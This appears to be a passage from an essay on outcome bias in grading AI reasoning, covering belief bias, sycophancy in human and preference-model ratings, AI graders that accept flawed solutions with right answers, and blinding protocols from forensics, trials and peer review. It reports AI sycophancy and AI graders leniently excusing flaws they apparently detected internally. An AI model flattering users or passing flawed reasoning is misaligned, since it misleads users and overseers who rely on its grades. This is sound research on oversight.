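In a choice between one valid and one invalid argument, the drop from 1.38 to 0.91 would lower the more analytic group's accuracy from about 84% to 74%, still above the other group's best of about 65%. An earlier study by Trippas and others found a similar result. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, that study found that belief also affected accuracy when people had higher cognitive ability, the syllogisms were complex and there was no time limit.

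A developer would choose similar conditions for grading difficult reasoning, with capable raters, long arguments and plenty of time. One likely reason that raters' own answers affect their grades is that careful people look for counterexamples mainly when they doubt the conclusion. If so, the best raters' grades would be the hardest to correct afterwards, which is a good reason to hide the conclusion from them.

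Raters can't grade a syllogism with its conclusion hidden, because they have to judge whether that conclusion follows from the premises. The outcome of a long reasoning trace is easier to hide, since most of its steps come before the end. But each step also reaches a small conclusion that the rater may or may not believe, so the rater's beliefs can still affect the grade when the final line is hidden.

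### How people rate AI answers that agree with them

Syllogism experiments ask people to judge whether an argument is valid. People who rate AI answers are more often asked which answer they prefer, so they can reward agreement without making a logical error. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analyzed ratings of this kind and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of people's preferences.

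The same team ran an experiment in which the raters were not the users. For each of 266 misconceptions, they paired an answer that convincingly endorsed it with one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Flattery can't explain the cases where they preferred the endorsement, because the answers weren't flattering them. They either shared the misconception or were persuaded by the answer.

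The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human ratings, did worse. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a response endorsing the misconception to one that corrected it with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred the endorsement to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Claude 2 is several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

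In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers from an AI that agreed with and validated them 9% higher in quality than answers from a less agreeable AI, and said they were 13% more likely to use the agreeable one again. Both results held whether people read a hypothetical exchange or chatted with the AI themselves.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. At least some of them therefore seem to have known that they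 were choosing it for something other than useful advice.

Ratings can fall when a response is too agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated responses to personal and work conflicts, with the responses ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated neutral or mildly affirming responses higher than critical or excessively agreeable ones.

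Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar ceiling. They used instructions to create an accuracy-first version of a language model and two versions that were sycophantic to different degrees, and compared these with an ordinary version that had no special instructions. In the study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and another 198 used it for feedback on emails. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps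 because the ordinary one already agreed with users so often.

These studies make it likely that a developer who trains on users' ratings will penalise disagreement, even if extra flattery gains nothing. It is less clear how much blinding would help, because the ratings cover an answer's tone as well as its conclusion, and cutting the last line would leave any praise in the rest of the answer. Using separate raters, as Shapira and colleagues suggested, would solve only part of the problem, since false answers could still persuade the crowd-workers in the misconception experiment.

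### Right answers with broken reasoning

Raters who solve a problem themselves can check that the trace reaches the same answer and then assume that its steps are fine. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of 1,001 solutions on which this shortcut always fails, because every solution reaches the expected answer through flawed reasoning.

One of their problems concerns Henry, who makes two stops on a 60-mile bike ride. The first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart they are. A sound solution notes that 40 miles remain after the first stop, and subtracts 15 to get 25. Sun and colleagues took sound solutions like this and damaged them in one of four ways. On Henry's problem, the four flaws would look like this:

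- **Missing premise:** the question no longer mentions the 15 miles, so it has no answer, but the solution subtracts 15 anyway.
- **Shuffled steps:** the solution subtracts 15 from 40 before it has worked out the 40.
- **Missing step:** the solution goes from "40 miles remain" straight to "so the stops are 25 miles apart".
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution announces in grand language that 25 is the only distance consistent with the ride, and never derives it.

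Two control sets had 861 solutions each. In one, both the reasoning and the answer were right, and in the other both were wrong. A grader who only checks answers would grade both control sets perfectly but miss every flaw in the main set. Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got a lower grade.

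Nine AI models and 195 adults in the United States did the task. Each person solved three problems, graded nine solutions to other problems, and earned a small bonus for each correct response. The table shows how often each group was right.

| Task | People | Nine AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Grading: sound reasoning, right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
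| Grading: flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Grading: flawed reasoning, right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

People did only 6.3 points worse at grading the flawed solutions with right answers than at solving problems. This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean measure of what a right answer does to a human grader. The closest comparison is between the two kinds of flawed solution, 80.3% against 74.5%. Those sets contain different mistakes, however. The solutions with wrong answers include slips of arithmetic, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. About one attempt in five at solving a problem also failed, so some graders probably had no correct answer of their own to be misled by. (Raters in that position may borrow the AI's answer instead, which is a problem that oversight experiments examine.)

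People did worst when a step was missing, with accuracy close to chance. Someone who knows that the answer is 25 can fill in "40 minus 15" without noticing that it isn't on the page. The instructions may have contributed. Sun and colleagues gave graders six worked examples, including one with shuffled steps and one with a missing premise, but none with a missing step. The scoring guide listed "logical leaps" as an error, but a grader could still reasonably give full marks to a solution that left out one subtraction.

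### Where the AI graders went wrong

Among the AI models, OpenAI's o1 caught the fewest flawed solutions with right answers (25.2%) and Claude Fable 5 caught the most (83.4%). GPT-5 caught 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 79%. Most models scored below the human average, but the comparison slightly favors people, who graded only grade-school problems while the models also graded harder ones. Nearly all the models were good at spotting circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly when a step was missing.

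Sun and colleagues considered whether the models had caught the deliberately wrong solutions in the control set, which another AI had written, just by recognising their style. They generated 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the sound ones, and the five models they retested still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them. The models had trouble specifically with flawed reasoning that reached a right answer.

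The models' written reasoning shows two kinds of grading error. Some models solved the problem themselves, confirmed the answer and then paid little attention to the steps. GPT-5.4 began one evaluation by noting that the final answer of 19 hours was correct, recalculated every figure, and dismissed the scrambled order of the steps as "not ideal". Other models went through the solution line by line but excused its flaws. DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution to Henry's problem never used the 15 miles, concluded that the student must have done the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks. GPT-6 Astra credited a circular solution with an equation that the solution did not contain.

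Training a model to grade steps did not solve the problem. Process reward models score each step of a solution separately. Sun and colleagues tested one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and it caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. The researchers suspect that the training labels are part of the cause. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model finish the solution from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap as it continues, so a faulty step can still get a high label. The step labels then bring information about the outcome into the training data.

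### Swapping the right answer for a wrong one

To test whether the right answer was causing these mistakes, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted as correct. They added 1 to each final answer, left the reasoning unchanged, and asked the models for a new verdict.

| Model | Verdicts that changed from "correct" to "incorrect" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% |
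| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% |

The grading prompt had already instructed these models to fail any solution with gaps or invalid steps, even if its final number was right. As with people, telling the graders to ignore the result was not enough to keep it from affecting their grades.

The swap shows that the right answer helped these solutions pass. It doesn't show that the models would have noticed the flaws with the answer hidden, because the wrong answer gave them a new reason to reject the solution. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had approved a circular piece of algebra. After the swap it rejected the solution, and the error it named was that the answer began with 22 instead of 21. A test of blinding would remove the answer and check whether graders then catch more flaws without rejecting more sound solutions. The percentages also cover only flawed solutions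 that each model had accepted before the swap. Qwen3-235B accepted so few circular ones that the researchers could not test them separately.

Dube, Rotello and Heit's question about people also applies to AI models, where a right answer might make a model worse at telling valid reasoning from flawed reasoning or might only make it more lenient. With models, researchers can look for evidence inside the system. Sun and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the reasoning is valid. For solutions with shuffled steps, the probe on GPT-oss-20B was right 84.0% of the time, while the model's own verdicts caught only 22.8% of the flaws. The model seems to have had information about these flaws that it didn't use, which looks more like leniency. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model, so the model may never have had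 that information. The evidence is mixed, because a similar probe did little better than chance when the researchers looked only at flawed solutions the model had accepted.

These results all come from school mathematics, where a capable grader's own answer is nearly always right. The study could therefore test only one of the two conflicts in the syllogism experiments. It has examples of bad reasoning that leads to an answer the grader accepts, but none of good reasoning that leads to an answer the grader rejects. In medicine, forecasting or politics, the grader's own answer may be wrong. Sound reasoning that reaches a different answer then resembles the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which the students in 1983 accepted only about half the time.

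## Ways of withholding the outcome, and how to test whether they work

A developer who wants raters to grade reasoning can delete the conclusion, reveal it later, show it to somebody else, or collect the grades before there is any result. Forensic laboratories and research groups already use similar procedures, and their experience helps show where each one fails.

### Deleting the conclusion

The simplest way to withhold the outcome is to have a program, or a person who won't be grading, remove the final line of the trace before the rater sees it.

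Models often state their conclusion more than once in a trace, so the editor has to search the whole text. They may give the answer at the start, repeat it in a summary, or check it by substituting it back into the problem. In the problem about Henry's bike ride, the check that 20 + 25 + 15 = 60 reveals the answer as clearly as the final line does. If the editor cuts the check too, the rater can't give the model credit for it.

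Another option is to keep the conclusion but disguise its subject. If a syllogism about cigarettes is rewritten as "No A are B, but some C are B, so some C are not A", raters can judge it without drawing on their opinions about cigarettes. An editor could likewise replace the names of two drugs in a medical trace with letters. But a rater who doesn't know which drugs the trace is about can't notice false claims about them.

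### Grading first and revealing the answer later

Fingerprint examiners compare an often partial or smudged mark from a crime scene with a clean print from a suspect. If they study the suspect's print first, they may start to see its features in the mark. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a guide from a forensic research centre at Iowa State University, describes a famous error of this kind. FBI examiners were wrongly certain that a print linked to the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Mayfield was Muslim and had represented a man accused of terrorism, which may have influenced the examiners.

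Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). It works as follows:

1. The examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene alone, and records the analysis and how confident they are in it.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. The examiner may revise a first analysis that was tentative. If they want to change one they were confident about, another examiner reviews the case blind, or the laboratory forbids the change.

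A fingerprint examiner must eventually see both prints to compare them, but should never receive information that the comparison doesn't require. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, notes that more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examinations mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

The limit on changes is important. An FBI study cited in the 2015 proposal found that when examiners wrongly identified a suspect, they had often substantially changed their first analysis after seeing the suspect's print.

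To apply this to a reasoning trace, a rater would grade the steps, record a confidence level and lock the grade before seeing the conclusion. The rater could then add a separate mark for anything the conclusion revealed, such as a copying error in the last line. The developer should keep both marks, since a revised grade may contain the bias that the first one avoided. Raters may also learn to report low confidence so that they can change their grades later. Requiring them to name the step that led to each revision would make this less tempting.

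An expanded version of the method helps to decide the order in which to reveal several pieces of information. Users of CSAFE's worksheet rate each piece from 1 to 5 on how strongly it could bias the examiner, how objective it is, and how relevant it is to the task. For a trace, the problem and the steps would come first because the rater needs them. The conclusion would follow, then the answer key. A customer's complaint about the advice would come last, if at all, because it is subjective and could easily sway the rater.

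### Giving the reasoning and the answer to different raters

A developer can also split the work so that one rater grades the steps and another person, or a program, compares the conclusion with the answer key. Dror calls this compartmentalization. For example, an investigator who collects a fingerprint has to know a good deal about the crime scene. That knowledge could influence a later comparison of the prints, so someone else should compare them.

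The raters must not see each other's verdicts either. Firearms examiners judge whether a bullet or cartridge case came from a particular gun, and a colleague then checks their conclusion. In the field study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, the odds that the two disagreed were about five times higher when the colleague did not know the first examiner's conclusion. If colleagues who knew it disagreed in 5% of cases, those who didn't would disagree in about 21%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026). The extra disagreement shows that colleagues who knew the first conclusion were not checking it independently, but it doesn't prove that the blind checks were more accurate, because the right answer is rarely known in real casework.

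When one rater grades the steps and another grades the answer, both can miss whether the answer follows from the steps. If a solution divides 16/64 correctly but then writes 4/1 as the answer, the first rater would approve the steps and the second would reject the answer, but neither would discover that the answer contradicts the step before it. Someone has to compare the answer with the steps after both marks are final.

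### Grading before there is a result

For predictions, raters can grade the reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model predicts in March whether a drug trial will succeed, and the results come out in September. A rater who grades the reasoning in March can't be influenced by the results. Some journals take a related approach by reviewing a study's methods without its results.

Raters who grade a trace before the outcome is known still see its prediction unless an editor removes it, and a rater who expects a trial to fail may be hard on a trace that predicts success. The software also has to lock the grade, or the rater could change it after learning the outcome. The method is slow, and it doesn't work for a mathematics problem whose answer already exists. But once the outcomes of many predictions are known, the developer can check whether the traces with better grades also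 made more accurate predictions.

### Blind analysis of data

Scientists have a similar problem when they analyse their own data. They may search hard for mistakes when a result disappoints them and stop looking when it pleases them. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) call this tendency "biased debugging" in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*.

Blind analysis hides the result until the analysts have made all their decisions. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) called for wider use of the method in the journal *Nature*. According to Inside Higher Ed's report on their essay, it was already common in several subfields of physics. Usually a computer program alters the data, for example by adding a secret constant to every measurement, which hides the true value but leaves the scatter visible. The physicists choose their methods and debug their software on the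 altered data, and only then see the real result.

In the version that Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen describe for psychology, a data manager keeps the real data and gives an analyst an altered copy. For example, if an experiment tests whether a reminder about fairness makes people share more money, the data manager shuffles which participant shared which amount. The analyst can still see how much people shared overall and who failed the comprehension questions, but not whether the reminder had an effect. The analyst writes and registers the complete analysis before receiving the real data. When the experiment repeats an earlier study, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen also want to show the shuffled data to the original researchers, so that they can raise objections before they know whether their finding was replicated.

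Nobody can shuffle the conclusions of reasoning traces in this way, because each conclusion depends on the steps that led to it. But raters can settle their marking rules before they see any conclusions. They could use a set of traces with the conclusions removed to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing step. Otherwise they may penalise a missing step only when the trace ends badly.

### Showing the same reasoning with different conclusions

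A developer can measure how much the outcome affects raters by preparing two versions of a trace with identical steps but different conclusions, randomly assigning each rater to one version, and comparing the grades for the steps. Any difference beyond chance comes from the conclusion.

Forensic researchers have run experiments like this on experts and members of the public. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints when researchers told them the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the 2025 study, researchers showed participants three possible matches for a criminal's face and attached a record of similar crimes to one of them at random. Participants thought this person looked more like the criminal, and more often misidentified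 them as the criminal.

Changing the conclusion of a reasoning trace may give raters a legitimate reason to object, as it did when Sun and colleagues added 1 to the final answers. This is less of a problem when the steps support more than one conclusion, as in a medical case with strong arguments for and against surgery. For other problems, the developer can leave the trace unchanged and vary only the note they show raters about whether its answer matched the answer key.

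The number of raters needed depends on the size of the bias. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect the size of the one in the repeated bypass experiment (a d of 1.10) takes about 14 raters per version, while detecting a small effect (0.2) takes about 400. The grades from this test should stay out of the training data, since some raters saw false information. The developer should also tell raters in advance that some of the material may be altered.

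### How the answer leaks out

Hiding an existing conclusion works only if raters can't figure it out, but they often can, either from the reasoning steps or by solving the problem themselves.

Later steps reveal more about the outcome. An editor can cut the trace off earlier, but that removes more reasoning that somebody should grade. Dror describes the same difficulty in autopsies, where a pathologist can't avoid seeing the dead person's race. One partial solution is to have a pathologist judge from X-rays, without knowing the person's race, whether the injuries fit a fall. Similarly, a developer could give a rater three or four steps from the middle of a long trace and ask only whether each follows from the ones before. This hides the conclusion well, but the rater won't notice if the whole approach is wrong.

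Editing the trace can't stop a capable rater from solving the problem, though it may still hide whether the trace reached the same answer. A developer therefore needs to find out how often raters know the trace's answer, and whether they learned it from the text.

### Measuring whether the blinding worked

Medical researchers who hide from patients whether they received a drug or a placebo sometimes ask them to guess. Bang's blinding index summarises the guesses. For a choice between two possibilities, it is

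(correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all raters,

where "all raters" includes those who answered "don't know". The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly.

Suppose 100 raters read trimmed traces about yes-or-no questions and guess what each trace concluded. If 70 are right, 10 are wrong and 20 don't know, the index is (70 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.6. We would expect the same result if 60 raters knew the conclusion and the other 40 had no idea. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) give 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one. They warn against relying too heavily on these limits, but 0.6 is well above both, so this blinding failed.

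Blinding can work in practice. In one trial, cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation had come from an AI or from a sonographer, a specialist who takes ultrasound images. For the AI's interpretations, 557 guesses were right, 427 were wrong and 756 were "don't know", which gives a blinding index of 0.07. The index for the sonographers' interpretations was 0.09.

The researchers calculated a separate index for each source, and a developer should do the same for each conclusion, because a combined index can be misleading. Suppose 90% of the traces reach the right answer. Raters who solve every problem correctly and assume the trace agrees with them will guess 90 out of 100 conclusions correctly and 10 wrongly, which gives an index of 0.8 even if they never read the steps.

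Comparing the guesses for different conclusions helps to distinguish these raters from a leak in the text. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, illustrate the comparison with an acupuncture trial. Among patients who had real acupuncture, 33 guessed real and 11 guessed sham. Among those who had the sham, 36 guessed real and 9 guessed sham. Petroff and colleagues count the blinding as a success because about the same share of each group (75% and 80%) believed they had the real treatment, so the patients' beliefs did not depend on what they had received. Bang's index is 0.50 for the real treatment and −0.60 for the sham, which would look like two different failures if the groups were not compared.

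For traces, the comparison requires some that reach the right answer and some that reach a wrong one on the same question. If 80% of raters guess that a trace concluded "yes", whatever it actually concluded, they are probably relying on their own answer. Any leniency towards traces they believe agree with them then applies to both kinds, so it distorts the comparison between them only slightly. If 80% guess "yes" for the traces that conclude "yes" but only 20% do for the others, the text is revealing the conclusion.

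"Don't know" is hard to interpret. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues were running, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another. They attribute the difference to how staff and patients talked to each other, and would remove the option and make everyone guess. A compromise is to allow "don't know" and then ask for a guess. In a surgical trial with 26 participants, described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, adding these guesses changed the index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. In the example with 100 raters, the index would stay at 0.6 if the 20 undecided raters split evenly and rise to 0.72 if 16 of them guessed correctly.

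Raters should make their guess after they lock the grade and before they see the conclusion. If they know about the question earlier, they may start looking for clues. Even then, the index can't establish why a guess was correct. CONSORT, the main reporting standard for clinical trials, once recommended testing whether blinding had worked but later dropped the advice. Price, Rees, Howick and their co-authors explain that such tests can mislead researchers about why blinding failed. For example, a patient who feels better may guess that they received the drug. Similarly, a rater who has solved the problem may guess that the trace reached the right answer.

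Blinding can be useful even when it scores poorly. In *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, Bang (2016) simulated trials with different patterns of guessing and found some evidence that partial blinding can be better than none.

### Correcting the grades instead of hiding the answer

When raters can't avoid knowing the conclusion, a developer can still correct for their leniency towards traces that match their own answers. It's hard to decide when to ask for those answers, because raters who write one down before reading the trace have committed themselves to it, which might make them less open to a different one. If they answer afterwards, the trace may already have persuaded them. The developer could ask a random half of the raters before they read the trace and the rest afterwards, then check whether the order changes the grades.

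Two papers from 2026 try to correct for bias without hiding anything. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) starts from a sample of reasoning steps that both people and an AI grader have marked. The researchers calculate how the AI's marks differ from the human ones, describe the difference to the AI in plain words, and ask it to grade new steps. Before the feedback, GPT-5-mini was too strict, especially near the end of a trace. In the last fifth it approved 59.9% of steps, while human labellers approved 92.1%. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that it confused whether a step was sound with how close it was to the final answer. After the feedback, the overall gap between its approval rate and the human one fell from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9.

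As the syllogism research would suggest, the feedback made GPT-5-mini more lenient but hardly improved its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy went from 57.1% to 58.3%, a difference within the noise.

LUCID also treats the human labels as correct, and Murugaboopathy and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a bias that the labelers share. The main set of labels came from Lightman and colleagues, whose labelers knew the correct final answer. If knowing the answer influenced their grades, LUCID would pass that influence on to the AI grader.

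Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the raters' preferences but give less weight to suspicious ones. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a preference reflects a cognitive bias. The training then multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a preference with a D of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. At a weight near zero, the formula treats the rater's choice as a coin toss, so the reward model learns almost nothing from it.

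They tested this on simulated raters. Each pair contained a sound answer and one that showed a known bias, and the labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained in the ordinary way gave the sound answer only 1.8% of the time. A model trained with the weights gave it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model without this training.

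The gain depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. The weights improved results by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by no more than one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. To correct for outcome bias in reasoning, the judge would have to notice that a rater had preferred a flawed trace because of its answer. Sun and colleagues found that many AI graders miss such flaws when the answer is right, so this judge might be weakest on flawed traces with correct answers, where the developer needs it most.

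Hiding the conclusion doesn't require anyone to recognise the bias, so it makes sense to try it first. Correction is more useful when the conclusion leaks through anyway.

### A complete protocol for the four solutions

The procedures fit together into one protocol, shown here for the four solutions to the problem of writing 16/64 in lowest terms.

1. An editor who won't grade removes the stated conclusion from each solution.
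2. A rater reads the problem and the remaining steps, marks the reasoning as sound or unsound, names the first faulty step, and gives a confidence level from 1 to 5. The software locks these marks.
3. The rater guesses whether the solution concluded 1/4 or something else, then writes down their own answer to the problem.
4. The software reveals the conclusion, and the rater marks whether it follows from the steps. Any change to the first mark goes into a separate field with a reason. If the rater's confidence was 4 or 5, the change also requires a review by a second rater who hasn't seen the conclusion.
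5. A program compares the conclusion with the answer key and stores the result where the raters can't see it.
6. For a small random sample, other raters see a note before grading that says the answer matched the key, or that it didn't. The software chooses the note at random. The developer uses these grades only to measure bias.

A careful rater would probably produce these marks:

| Solution | Steps the rater sees | Reasoning | Guess about the conclusion | Conclusion follows from the steps | Answer matches the key |
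|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean division | Divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1 and 4 | Sound | 1/4 (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| Slip | Divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1 and 4 | Sound | 1/4 (wrong) | No | No |
| Lucky cancellation | Strike out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | Unsound | 1/4 (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| Subtraction | Take 15 from top and bottom | Unsound | Something else (correct) | Yes | No |

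The separate marks distinguish all four solutions. The solution with the slip loses a mark only for its last line, and the one with the lucky cancellation gets no credit for reasoning even though its answer is right.

The blinding fails on such an easy problem. With three correct guesses and one wrong, the index is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. It is 1 for the two solutions that end in 1/4 and 0 for the other two. The rater who called the lucky cancellation unsound almost certainly knew that it led to the right answer, and a less careful rater might have accepted it. Four guesses are far too few for a real test, so a developer would calculate the index over hundreds of traces and separately for each type of problem.

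The developer should store the result of that test with the grades. *Who knew?*, an article about vague claims of "double-blind" trials, includes a suitable form. It lists who was blind, what information the researchers withheld, how they withheld it, and whether the blinding was compromised. For these four solutions, the developer would list the reasoning rater as blind, the conclusion and the answer key as the information withheld, and deleting the final line as the method, and would record that the blinding was compromised.

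## Peer review without the results

Scientific journals decide what to publish through peer review, in which researchers from the same field read a manuscript and advise the editor. These reviewers have much the same job as someone who grades a reasoning trace. They should judge whether the methods can answer the question, but a normal manuscript also includes the results. Many journals hide the authors' names to guard against favouring famous people, but reviewers still see the results. A few journals have tried hiding those too.

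### One experiment in five versions

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a made-up paper to 75 people who had refereed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, and 67 returned a review. The journal championed behaviourist psychology, and the paper dealt with whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, a question on which behaviourists had strong opinions. Critics argued that it does, and behaviourists replied that rewards often increase interest. In the fictitious experiment, one group of preschool children won toys for solving puzzles and two comparison groups did not. Weeks later, the researchers supposedly checked which children still enjoyed the puzzles.

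Every referee read the same introduction and methods. In one version the rewarded children stayed most interested, which suited behaviourists. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels so that the results went against behaviourists. Two more versions had ambiguous results, with a discussion that leaned one way or the other. The last group read no results at all, and Mahoney told them that the editor would assess the missing parts separately. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant "reject" and 6 meant "accept".

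| Version | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Referees who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
| Mixed results, welcome discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

Referees rated identical methods 1.8 points higher when they liked the results. Unlike the bypass experiments, this one included referees who saw no results. They scored the methods almost midway between the scores for welcome and unwelcome results, which suggests that welcome results raise the grade and unwelcome ones lower it. But the groups were small, and their score did not differ reliably from the others.

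In their recommendations, however, blinded referees were about as generous as those who liked the results, so they seem to have given the paper the benefit of the doubt. One blinded referee recommended publication on condition that the missing sections were as well written as the rest.

The last column of the table shows how often referees noticed an accidental typing mistake. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Most referees who disliked the results noticed the mistake, and most who liked them did not. The blinded referees' rate was in between, although they had only this one clue, while the others could also see a table with data for 12 children.

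Unwelcome results made referees check harder, and the extra checking found a real mistake. Hiding the results removes the bias, but it also removes this motive to check, so blinded raters probably need another reason to look for errors, such as having to name the weakest step in the reasoning.

Hiding the results also wouldn't make referees agree. Mahoney's referees predicted that their ratings of the methods would agree at 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. Mahoney suggested results-free review as a remedy for the bias, but pointed out that this disagreement would remain and that training referees to agree might only teach them the same prejudices. Unlike a journal with two or three referees per paper, developers can average out independent disagreement by collecting more grades.

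### The penalty for finding nothing

Later experiments have mostly compared studies that found an effect with studies that found none, whatever the reviewer believed beforehand. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises a trial that Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues ran with two orthopaedic journals and published in 2010. The researchers sent a fabricated report of a medical trial to 238 reviewers, and 210 replied. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, received a version in which the treatment worked, and the rest received one in which it made no difference.

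Reviewers recommended publication 97.3% of the time for the positive version and 80.0% of the time for the version in which the treatment made no difference, so they were about seven times as likely to withhold a recommendation from the no-difference version. They also gave the methods section an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version, though the two sections were identical. The researchers had planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference one. Mahoney's accident showed the same pattern, but this trial planned its errors and had many more reviewers. Nobody reviewed the paper without its results, so the trial can't show how many errors reviewers would have found if the results had been hidden.

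The size of the bias varies. *Metascience on Peer Review* describes an experiment in a conference's real review process, in which researchers varied how original a study was and whether its main result was statistically significant. Reviewers preferred significant results, but according to the magazine Discover, the few earlier experiments of this kind had generally found larger effects.

Thinking less of a study that found nothing isn't always a mistake. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if data like theirs would turn up less than 5% of the time without a real effect. Any other result is a null result, which may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too weak to detect one. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Textbook designs aim for 80% power, but Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying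 the means*, note that studies with power as low as 20% are common.

If half of the hypotheses researchers test are true, a significant result from a study with 20% power raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 50% to 80%, while a null result lowers it only to 46%. A reader learns very little from that null result and can reasonably find it less important. With 80% power, a null result is much more informative because it lowers the chance to 17%.

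None of this justifies a lower grade for the methods. A study with 20% power was just as weak before anyone saw its results. Button and colleagues argue that reviewers often forgive such weaknesses when the result is significant, because the researchers found the effect "despite the limitations", but treat them as fatal when it is null.

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists short descriptions of research projects, varying the result but not the strength of the study. In one project, professors had given low-income students $8,000 towards college and measured how many finished a degree. Some economists read that the grant had raised completion by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. Both versions had the same sample size and the same standard error, which measures how precise an estimate is.

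The economists estimated that null results had a 14.1 percentage point lower chance of publication, roughly 43% instead of 57%. They also rated the quality of these studies 0.37 standard deviations lower. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did. When a null result contradicted what experts had predicted, the economists lowered its chance of publication by a further 6.3 points.

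In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers rated the precision of each main result. They rated null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones, although the true precision was identical. This gap is hard to defend as a different standard of quality, because precision has a correct answer. Only 3.4% of the economists invited to the main experiment took part, so they may not represent the profession. They were also predicting what a journal would do with a summary, which is easier than reviewing a paper.

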